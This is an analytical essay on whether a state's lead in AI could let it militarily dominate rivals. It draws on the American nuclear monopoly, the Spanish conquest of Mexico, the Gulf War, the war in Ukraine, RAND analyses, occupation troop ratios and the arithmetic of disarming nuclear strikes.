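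Counts of conquests are less reassuring than they seem, because after 1945 strong states often controlled weaker ones without annexing them. The Soviet Union crushed Hungary's revolt in 1956 and installed a friendlier government, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978. Borders barely changed in either case. If one state dominated all the others in this way, the period might appear in the datasets as unusually peaceful.

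### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States is the only great power to have had nuclear weapons while its main rival had none. Its monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The American economy had also come through the war undamaged, while the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people.

The United States got surprisingly little out of its nuclear monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with at the London conference of September 1945. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded nothing. Over the next few years Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and Czech communists seized power in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Washington sent Britain B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, though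 these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade eleven months later, after an airlift had made it ineffective. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but more stubborn in negotiations, because he didn't want to look intimidated.

The monopoly was also much weaker than it looked from outside. David Alan Rosenberg reconstructed it from declassified records in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983). The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. None of them was assembled. Each weighed 10,000 pounds and took 39 men more than two days to put together. To load one, a crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the bomber over it and hoist the bomb into the bay. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry atomic weapons, and all belonged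 to one group in New Mexico. David Lilienthal, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded that President Truman was shocked when Lilienthal told him in April 1947 how small the stockpile was.

The crews weren't ready either. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, who had just taken over Strategic Air Command, ordered all his bombers to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his own account, not one completed the mission as planned.

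Military planners meanwhile wrote increasingly ambitious plans, based on the stockpiles they expected to have.

| Plan | Date | Atomic bombs | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | May 1948 | 50 | 20 cities |
| Trojan | Winter 1948–49 | 133 | 70 cities |
| Offtackle | December 1949 | 220, plus 72 in reserve | 104 urban areas |

All three were plans for fighting a war that the Soviet Union had started. Halfmoon assumed that American troops would have to leave continental Europe at the start and that bombers would do most of the early fighting from bases in Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa. Truman disliked it and asked for an alternative that used no atomic weapons, partly because he still thought an international agreement might ban them.

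### The Harmon Report

The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of officers from all three services, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force, what an atomic offensive would achieve. The committee, which reported in May 1949, analyzed the Trojan plan's attack on 70 cities and assumed that every bomb would reach its aiming point.

Even on that assumption, the predicted results fell well short of victory. Harmon's committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but that the Soviet Union could later recover the loss. The attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and make life much harder for 28 million more. But it would not "per se, bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the leaders' hold on the country. Most Soviet citizens would probably think it confirmed what their government had told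 them about foreign powers. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would slow it later.

Even so, the committee called atomic attack the only way to quickly do serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and it wanted the United States to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible at the start of a war.

The estimated death toll was about a tenth of what the Soviet Union had suffered between 1941 and 1945 without surrendering, so the committee's doubt that the offensive would force a surrender seems well founded. Rivalry between the services doesn't easily explain that doubt, since the chairman came from the service with the most to gain from a favorable report. If anything, the estimate overstated the offensive's effects, because the committee assumed that Soviet fighters, bad navigation and the kind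 of failure LeMay had just seen over Dayton would not interfere. A second Pentagon study in early 1950 did examine delivery and found that shortages of bases, fuel and supplies would prevent the Air Force from carrying out the whole offensive.

### The case for preventive war

Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any unfriendly power to make atomic weapons once that power began making them. Winston Churchill, then out of office, argued in 1948 that the West should press its demands while it alone had the bomb.

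The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known example. He mostly proposed an ultimatum, under which Moscow would accept international control of atomic energy or face war, though Hendrycks and colleagues write that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. In a letter of May 1948 he predicted that Soviet troops would overrun western Europe in such a war and cause destruction that no reconquest could undo, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting.

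Preventive war never became policy, and officials who raised the idea publicly got into trouble. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's few atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him. That September, Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

### Why the United States held back

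The simplest explanation for why the United States did not dictate terms to the Soviet Union is that it had too few bombs, and for 1945 to 1948 this is nearly sufficient. A country with 13 unassembled bombs could not have done it. But the shortage was partly a choice. A government bent on domination would have built bombs faster, and Washington thought it had time. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

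Soviet conventional strength was the second obstacle. Western intelligence credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions, and American planners believed these could reach the Channel even if American bombs destroyed Soviet cities. Attacking the Soviet Union therefore risked losing Western Europe. Later research by Matthew Evangelista found that only about a third of the divisions were at full strength, but American leaders had to act on what they believed at the time.

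Moral and political restraint is harder to measure. Truman told Lilienthal in July 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and he refused to hand custody of the stockpile to the armed forces. NSC-68, the government's secret strategy review of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably wouldn't make the Kremlin give in. Since the review gave both reasons, nobody can tell whether either alone would have been enough.

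Later years help a little to separate these reasons for American restraint. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 120, so a shortage of bombs was no longer much of a reason. In a memorandum that September, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His administration then formally rejected preventive war. But by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons against American allies.

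China is a clearer test of political restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China had no bomb to retaliate with and the proposed strike was small, but President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China's first test. This suggests that restraint played some part, though Johnson also faced an election and a war in Vietnam.

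### Would a larger lead end in the same restraint?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani separates whether AI could defeat a rival's nuclear forces from how that ability would lead to geopolitical dominance. She and Winter-Levy cite American restraint in the 1940s as a reason to doubt that it would do so automatically. The example shows that a state with a dramatic technological lead does not always try to rule its rivals.

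The American nuclear monopoly offers much less reassurance about a lead of the kind Aschenbrenner describes. Two of the three explanations for American restraint concern the bomb's limits, and an AI system that could disarm a rival and stop its army would remove both. It might also weaken the third, moral reluctance. Truman was repelled by a weapon that killed civilians by the hundred thousand, but a leader who could disable an opponent's forces with few deaths would face a different moral choice and might even present the attack as humane. Atomic bombs also could not police a conquered country, so a victorious United States in 1948 would still have needed soldiers to occupy the Soviet Union, the largest country on earth. Aschenbrenner's robot armies, if they ever existed, would reduce that need.

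The restraint also came from one particular government. The United States was a democracy, already the world's richest country, and fairly content with its position. We don't know what Stalin would have done with a four-year nuclear monopoly.

In other ways, a future leader whose country was ahead in AI would be in a weaker position than Truman was. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during the American monopoly, whereas this leader would face several nuclear-armed states. By the inequality in the previous section, even a small chance of retaliation could make an attack not worth the risk. Truman could also wait because he thought the monopoly would last for years. A government that expected its AI lead to last six months might feel much more pressure to use it.

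### Cortés and the Aztecs

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors in one sentence, without discussing how the Spaniards won. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Two years later he controlled the ruins of Tenochtitlan, capital of an empire of several million people. Judged by those figures alone, the conquest looks like a clear case of technology beating numbers.

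Steel, horses and cannon helped the Spaniards, but the Aztecs still drove them out of the capital in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them in a night. The survivors escaped to Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had joined Cortés the year before. Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed them, but it sheltered them, and its workers helped build the 13 small warships that later won control of the lake around the capital. When the final siege began in 1521, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards and, by his own count, more than 50,000 Tlaxcalans on his side. Historians such as Ross Hassig and Matthew Restall therefore describe the conquest as in large part a war among Mesoamericans, in which the Spaniards decided the outcome and afterwards took power.

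Smallpox, which had arrived in Mexico with another Spanish expedition in 1520, had meanwhile reached Tenochtitlan. It killed a large share of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, who had organised the resistance. The Aztecs had no immunity, unlike most of the Spaniards. The disease also struck the Spaniards' indigenous allies, but it hit the defenders in the months when they needed to regroup.

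The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended a version of the analogy in a 2020 essay, "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover". He added the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with forces of roughly one to two thousand men. Asian populations had already been exposed to smallpox, so disease can't explain those victories, which makes them a good counterexample to attributing all such conquests to disease. Kokotajlo argues that a modest lead in technology and experience, combined with skill at exploiting local divisions, can be enough for a small group to take over a region. But Albuquerque took ports and sea lanes without conquering India, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

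Cortés's allies make the analogy more worrying in one respect, since they suggest that a state leading in AI need not defeat everyone alone. It could recruit states that resent its rival, or factions inside the rival, and turn on them later. But no one in the Americas could strike back at Spain. If Cortés had failed, the Spanish crown would have lost a few hundred adventurers on an expedition it had not authorised. *L* in the earlier inequality was therefore close to zero, so he could gamble on poor odds. A state attacking a nuclear power would risk its own cities. The Aztecs had also never heard of Spain until its ships appeared, whereas governments today watch each other's AI programmes closely.

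### How much a few cases can prove

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a state can be the only one with a frightening weapon and not use it for conquest. The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that a small force with a technical edge can bring down a much larger state. Each case is enough to disprove a universal claim, but we can't tell from either how often such things happen.

Four years is a very short test, so American restraint from 1945 to 1949 is compatible with an unacceptably high risk of preventive war. A government with a monopoly and a 10 per cent chance each year of launching such a war would still get through four years without one about 66 per cent of the time. With a 25 per cent chance each year, it would do so nearly a third of the time.

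The conquistador cases have a different weakness: people remember them because they succeeded. Spain did not take the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and held out until Spanish rule in Chile ended. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. The Mapuche and the Ethiopians, unlike the Aztecs, had time to acquire their enemies' technology.

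## What recent wars show about a technological lead

Defenders can blunt a technological lead if they have time to learn, and that time has varied greatly between modern wars. Iraq's army had 100 hours to adapt once the ground war began in 1991. Russia and Ukraine have been fighting a full-scale war since 2022, and each has copied or countered much of the technology the other has used.

### The Gulf War

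In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and he says the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. He puts coalition deaths at 292 and Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, and he writes that these were enough even though none of them was "godlike".

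Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, agrees that the result was extraordinary. By his count, 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times higher. Every published forecast had overestimated coalition casualties by at least a factor of three. But Biddle thinks technology produced this result only because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes.

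He starts with evidence that better weapons can't fully explain the outcome. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of bombing, and at least 600 of them fought back. US Marines attacked in 1960s tanks without thermal sights or modern armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had new ones. At the US Army's training centre in California, American units with the newest tanks almost always lost mock battles to a well-drilled opponent simulating Soviet-made T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had. He also disputes Aschenbrenner's account of the numbers, because the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis across the whole theatre. In several of the main battles, though, the Iraqis had equal or larger forces and were still destroyed.

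In the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991, an American cavalry troop with nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, that troop and two neighbouring ones had destroyed 113 and lost one vehicle and one soldier to Iraqi fire.

The Iraqis belonged to the Republican Guard, the best part of the army, but they had prepared badly. They had heaped sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The sand gave no protection and showed the Americans where to aim. Their forward observation posts sent no warning, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the attack came. Some mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to the shelters.

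The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation, vehicle by vehicle. Biddle used it to replay the fight with different Iraqi mistakes and different American equipment.

| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning (as in the real battle) | All | 2 |
| No warning | All | 5 |
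| Poor positions | All | About 2 |
| Neither | All | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Thermal sights let American gunners see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis in the sandstorm, but they can't see a tank hidden below ground level, so the fight happens at close range, where both sides can shoot. American skill also mattered. When Biddle kept the Iraqi mistakes but let the American formation straggle, as a poorly trained unit might, American losses rose from two vehicles to more than 25.

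Other analysts disagreed. Daryl Press argued that the coalition's technology and its skill were each enough to win by a wide margin. As evidence for technology, he cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where he thought American tanks were nearly invulnerable even at short range. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) replied that at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored between four and 11 hits in total there, against exposed targets at point-blank range, and still knocked out four American tanks. He added that Press had explained why the victory was easy, when the puzzle was why losses were ten times lower than in earlier easy victories.

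The simulation covers one battle and assumes the Iraqis had American-level skill in everything except the two mistakes. The figure of almost 50 lost vehicles therefore estimates the losses an excellent army could have inflicted with Iraqi equipment. To inflict the same losses, the real Iraqi army would have needed to improve far more than its trenches.

Biddle's results support Aschenbrenner more than summaries of them usually suggest. Against the full set of American technology, correcting one of the two mistakes gained the Iraqis almost nothing. Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's weapons are, the closer to perfect the defence must be. A much larger lead than in 1991 might leave the defender no room for error. AI might also provide the skill that Biddle thinks so important, by planning attacks and directing weapons. It could help the weaker side too, because software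 can watch for an approaching enemy without getting tired. Which side gains more depends on how far behind the weaker side's AI is.

### Ukraine

Drones have changed the war in Ukraine more than any other new weapon. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that small battlefield drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small explosive drones never reached their targets. Ukraine can tolerate this failure rate because each drone costs hundreds of dollars and a tank costs millions. The drones' share of losses overstates what they could do alone, because mines and artillery often stop a vehicle before a drone destroys it.

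Countermeasures have come quickly. American Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by satellite signals, were very accurate when they arrived in 2022. Within months Russian jamming had cut their success rate below 10 per cent, according to Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post reported in 2024, and Ukraine stopped using them. Both sides also learned to jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Russia then fielded drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jammers can't affect, and Ukraine copied them. Troops now hang nets over roads and ram incoming drones with their own.

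The war in Ukraine has involved less autonomy than many people assume. In his September 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who had visited Ukraine that year, reported that people remotely piloted most of the drones on both sides. Such a drone is useless if jamming breaks its link to the pilot, but many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres after a person has chosen the target. This makes jamming less effective, but these drones are still far from being able to plan and fight battles on their own.

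The front has sometimes moved quickly. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv, and in August 2024 they crossed a lightly guarded border into Russia's Kursk region. But Russia stopped both advances and recovered nearly all the lost ground in Kursk within a year. Ukraine's main offensive in 2023 failed against deep minefields. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia gained about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, which is 0.7 per cent of Ukraine.

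Drones help explain this deadlock, because commanders can no longer gather tanks near the front without the enemy seeing them. The two sides also have similar technology. They buy many of the same commercial parts, often from China, and they capture and study each other's weapons. Neither has had a lead like the coalition's in 1991, so the war doesn't show what such a lead would do today.

The war in Ukraine shows that a small lead may last only weeks or months. A state with much better AI might escape this pattern by inventing weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this. But soldiers in Ukraine could often beat a new weapon without fully understanding it, using things as simple as nets, so a more inventive attacker would still have to worry about cheap fixes.

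### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. Agents had smuggled the drones into the country and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Pilots steered them over Russia's mobile phone network, and the security service said software took over when a drone lost its signal. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

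Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that it had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about ten. Kristensen and Korda's count of Russia's long-range bombers, which fell from about 67 to about 60, fits the lower estimate better. Some of these aircraft can carry nuclear cruise missiles, so Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, had used cheap conventional ones to damage the nuclear forces of a country with thousands of warheads.

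This makes Aschenbrenner's idea that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces seem more plausible. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of a nuclear force to hit. The operation took 18 months to prepare, destroyed perhaps a tenth of the bombers, and left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched. It also revealed the method, so Russia could inspect lorries and move its aircraft afterwards. A state attempting a disarming strike would need every part of a much larger operation to succeed at the first attempt.

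Russia answered Ukraine's attack with conventional missiles and drones, even though its published nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy attacks military sites in a way that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Moscow presumably judged that the loss didn't threaten its ability to retaliate. A patient attacker might conclude that it could wear down a rival's nuclear forces in small steps. That would be a dangerous conclusion to draw from one case, because Ukraine could not have followed up with a nuclear strike. Moscow would have much more to fear from the same attack by the United States.

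### AI in American operations against Iran

The American military now uses AI in its operations. In the June 2026 interview *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Michael Depp say the most notable case is Iran, where the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning. They say the Pentagon is concentrating on such uses, along with operations and office work, and gives lower priority to bringing AI into nuclear operations.

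Analysis and planning limit how fast an air force can fight. Staff have to sort through images and reports, choose targets and match aircraft to them. Software that speeds up this work could let a commander attack more targets in a day, or strike before a target moves. It could also spread mistakes faster if people approve its suggestions without checking them.

It is hard to tell how much AI contributes to American success against a country like Iran. In June 2025 American stealth bombers struck two Iranian nuclear sites and all returned safely, while a US submarine hit a third site with cruise missiles. Israel had already spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences. The United States would have had a huge advantage over Iran even without AI. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these operations are closer to the Gulf War than to a war between great powers.

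### RAND's four competitions

Because recent wars offer little direct evidence about advanced AI, some analysts have tried to reason from basic features of warfare. The RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Zachary Burdette and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI could affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the argument in detail.

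On quantity against quality, the RAND analysts use an equation that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose that side A has *A* aircraft, each destroying enemies at rate *a*, and side B has *B* aircraft, each destroying enemies at rate *b*. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle, and side A wins if *aA*² is larger than *bB*². Because the numbers are squared, aircraft that are nine times as lethal as the enemy's make up for only a threefold disadvantage in numbers. In the RAND example, 300 fighters face 950 cheap drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

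The nine-to-one figure comes from comparing the German Me 262 jet of the Second World War with the American propeller-driven P-51. The analysts think this is about as large an advantage as any state could have over a sophisticated rival. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as about 200 crewed fighters, so the side with the larger force also spends less. If both sides spent the same, each crewed fighter would have to be more than 22 times (4.7 squared) as lethal as a drone for its side to win.

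Lanchester's equations assume that every aircraft can fire at the enemy from the start. If the 950 drones arrived in three equal waves, the 300 fighters would beat each wave in turn and end with nearly 240 left. Short range, jamming or a shortage of runways could easily split up a swarm like this. The nine-to-one limit also applies only between advanced rivals. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition in 1991 destroyed about 100 Iraqi tanks for each one it lost. He expects superintelligence to open gaps of that size between countries that are now close rivals.

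Quantity therefore doesn't clearly favour either the leader or the countries behind it. A country with weaker AI could offset the leader's better weapons with many cheap ones. But a leader that could automate its factories might have both better weapons and more of them. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), another RAND paper, suggests that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces.

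Burdette and colleagues disagree with those who expect AI to make the battlefield transparent. They imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that would manage deception. Such a system could direct thousands of decoys, transmit false radio traffic, and move real forces when no satellite was overhead. It could protect a missile launcher by making a hundred other objects look like one. They also note that combining data from many sensors into one correct picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly, however powerful the computer.

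That mathematical point is weaker than it sounds. Software often finds good solutions to NP-hard problems in practice, such as planning delivery routes, and a searcher may not need a perfect picture. Burdette and colleagues' argument about limited information is stronger, because even a superintelligent system can't analyse data that its sensors never collected. A conqueror would also have to find nearly all of its opponents' nuclear weapons. The outcome will differ between mobile launchers and submarines, which the next section covers.

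AI offers a would-be conqueror less advantage in the other two competitions. A central AI commander would still lack information that units at the front have, so the analysts expect armies to keep giving local commanders a goal and letting them choose how to reach it. In cyber conflict, attackers now have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw. The analysts think AI could help defenders more than attackers by writing software with fewer flaws, though an enemy that took over an AI security system would gain access to everything it protects.

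### From a better model to a better army

Even a large lead in AI research gives a state no military advantage until its forces have the equipment and know how to use it. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Jake Steckler (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that hold back the use of military AI, with autonomous drones as his main example. The US Army wants at least a million drones by 2028, but the country doesn't yet have the industry to build small drones on that scale. It would need far more manufacturing capacity, as well as substitutes that don't yet exist for Chinese components. Using the drones well would also require changes to doctrine, training and supply. Steckler warns that once a major war begins it may be too late to make these changes. He notes that software-only AI tools are easier to spread, though they also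 meet institutional resistance.

In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that affected militaries through communications, logistics and manufacturing as well as weapons. They conclude that most predictions about military AI focus too much on particular weapons and badly underestimate how long the main effects will take to appear.

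Slow adoption makes a sudden bid for world conquest less likely, because rivals would see new factories and military units appearing. If superintelligence could design the factories and rewrite the doctrine, as believers in fast progress argue, that might remove some delays, but it would still take time to pour concrete, mine metals and test machines. The longer this takes, the less useful a lead of a few months is.

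### How many people does an occupation need?

A state that defeated and disarmed its rivals would still have to control their people if it wanted to conquer them. Estimates of the force this would take usually start from James Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, argued that the size of the force depends mainly on the number of inhabitants, not guerrillas. Most of the work is protecting people and cutting off their support for the guerrillas, which has to happen wherever people live. He counted soldiers and police together.

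| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after October 1945 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States | 2.3 |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland | About 20 |

Twenty per 1,000 became a common rule of thumb. For a country of 1.4 billion people, roughly the population of China or India, it gives

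1,400,000,000 × 20/1,000 = 28,000,000.

A force of 28 million is more than the roughly 20 million people now on active duty in all the world's armed forces. To occupy the rest of the world, nearly eight billion people, the United States would need almost 160 million personnel, nearly half its population. Quinlivan also showed that troops need time to rest and retrain. If a third of an army is deployed at any time on six-month tours, each unit gets only a year at home between tours. Even at that rate, keeping 28 million troops deployed would take an army of 84 million.

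The 20 per 1,000 figure is much less solid than the arithmetic. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and said that enough troops were necessary for success but didn't guarantee it. The foreword to John McGrath's *Troop Density*, a later US Army history, says the standard rests on "questionable assumptions". Troop ratios in other cases vary widely. The U.S. Army notes that France and its local allies reached nearly 60 per 1,000 in Algeria and still lost, and that Russia had more than 150 per 1,000 in Chechnya in 2003. One statistical estimate from past campaigns puts the chance of success at 50 per cent with 16 troops per 1,000 and 75 per cent with 40. The Dupuy Institute studied 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that results closely followed the ratio of government forces to insurgents. Governments with more than ten times as many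 fighters as the rebels nearly always won.

If the number of rebels matters most, occupying a country that has given up might take fairly few troops. At Germany's ratio of 2.2 per 1,000 residents, occupying a country of 1.4 billion people would take about three million personnel. But Germany had surrendered after years of devastation, and many Germans in the western zones feared the Soviet Union more than the Americans. A conqueror can also recruit local people. In Malaya, police and special constables, most of them locals, made up about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time personnel. This fits Liberman's finding that occupiers of industrial countries relied heavily on existing police and officials.

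### Could machines replace the soldiers?

Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police, mass surveillance, and AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent. He presents this mainly as a way for a dictator to keep power at home, but a conqueror could try to use the same tools abroad. The occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan are a partial test, because the United States had far better technology than its opponents.

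Quinlivan's ratio implied 500,000 foreign troops for Iraq's 25 million people, or 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016). General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress before the invasion that stabilising the country would take several hundred thousand. The actual number was much lower. In October 2003, StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* put foreign troops at 6 per 1,000 inhabitants in Iraq and 0.5 in Afghanistan. It described most of Iraq as peaceful, but by 2006 the country was in a civil war.

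Drones and surveillance did not make up the difference. American forces watched roads and towns from the air for years, kept camera balloons over Afghan cities, and collected fingerprints and iris scans from millions of people. These tools helped them find and kill individual insurgents, but the insurgents recruited others. Violence in Iraq fell sharply in 2007 and 2008, when American, allied and Iraqi forces together reached about 20 per 1,000 inhabitants and many Sunni fighters changed sides. Biddle and two co-authors later argued that neither the extra troops nor the change of sides would have been enough alone. The Afghan government that the United States had built had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but it collapsed in August 2021 as American troops were leaving.

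Better technology might have helped in those years, when drones recorded far more video than people could watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 partly to let software do the watching. AI that could follow every phone and face in a country would be far more capable, but people would still have to carry out arrests and searches until robots could do that work. In China's Xinjiang region, which has some of the world's most intensive automated surveillance, cameras and software seem to have increased the demand for police. The government hired heavily to run the system, and Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in a single year from 2016, in a region of roughly 24 million people.

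The United States also operated under limits that a ruthless conqueror might ignore. It wanted the Iraqi and Afghan governments to survive without it, and it avoided many forms of collective punishment. But harsher methods don't necessarily require fewer troops. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* compares past campaigns and finds that foreign forces relying on coercion needed more troops per inhabitant than those trying to win people over. The ratio of 150 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in Chechnya fits that pattern.

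If robots could patrol, search and arrest people as well as soldiers do, and did nine-tenths of the work, the human force needed for 1.4 billion people would fall from 28 million to 2.8 million, alongside about 25 million robots if each replaced one person. No state can build such robots today, but 25 million would be a small number if factories turned out billions of drones, as Aschenbrenner expects. Quinlivan's numbers are therefore a serious obstacle for a conqueror with today's armies and a much smaller one for the conqueror Aschenbrenner describes, who would still have to overcome his rivals' nuclear weapons first.

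## Calculations of a disarming nuclear strike

Governments keep secret their estimates of whether they could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, but academics have published models based on public figures for missiles, silos and submarines. The method is simple and fairly standard, and disagreements are mostly about the inputs, especially the chance of finding a mobile weapon.

### Counting the survivors

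A modeller lists the targets and estimates three chances for each: that the attacker knows where the weapon is, that the attack would destroy it, and that the attack arrives before the victim fires it. Multiplying the three gives *k*, the chance of eliminating that weapon. With *N* equally vulnerable targets and independent outcomes, the attacker should expect *N*(1 − *k*) survivors, and the chance that nothing survives is *k*ᴺ. For 200 targets the results are:

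| Chance of eliminating each target | Expected survivors | Chance of no survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attack that eliminates each target with 99 per cent probability has an 87 per cent chance of leaving at least one weapon. Each of the three probabilities multiplied to give *k* must be higher than *k* itself. If each is 99 per cent, *k* is only 97 per cent, and the attacker should expect about six weapons to survive and has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of destroying every weapon.

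A disarming strike is harder when there are more targets. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of China's roughly 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, about five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be below 1 per cent. The number of survivors is also a poor measure of the damage they could do, since one surviving submarine could do far more than one silo missile.

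The calculation also depends on whether the target has time to launch its missiles on warning, before the attack arrives. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that an American president must give the order at least nine minutes before impact for all the silo missiles to escape. Against ordinary ballistic missiles, the president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed the attack. Against hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly lower and so appear on radar later, that could shrink to two minutes. Satellites would still detect both the launch and the hot vehicle in flight, so the United States could stop requiring radar confirmation. This would protect the missiles, but the decision to launch would then rely on one kind of sensor.

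### Errors with a common cause

The table assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the strike works perfectly unless a single software fault, with a 1 per cent chance of occurring, ruins all of it. Each target still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the expected number of survivors is still two. But the chance that no weapons survive rises from 13 per cent to 99 per cent, and in the remaining 1 per cent of cases all 200 survive. Shared errors can therefore raise the chance of complete success but also make a failure far worse.

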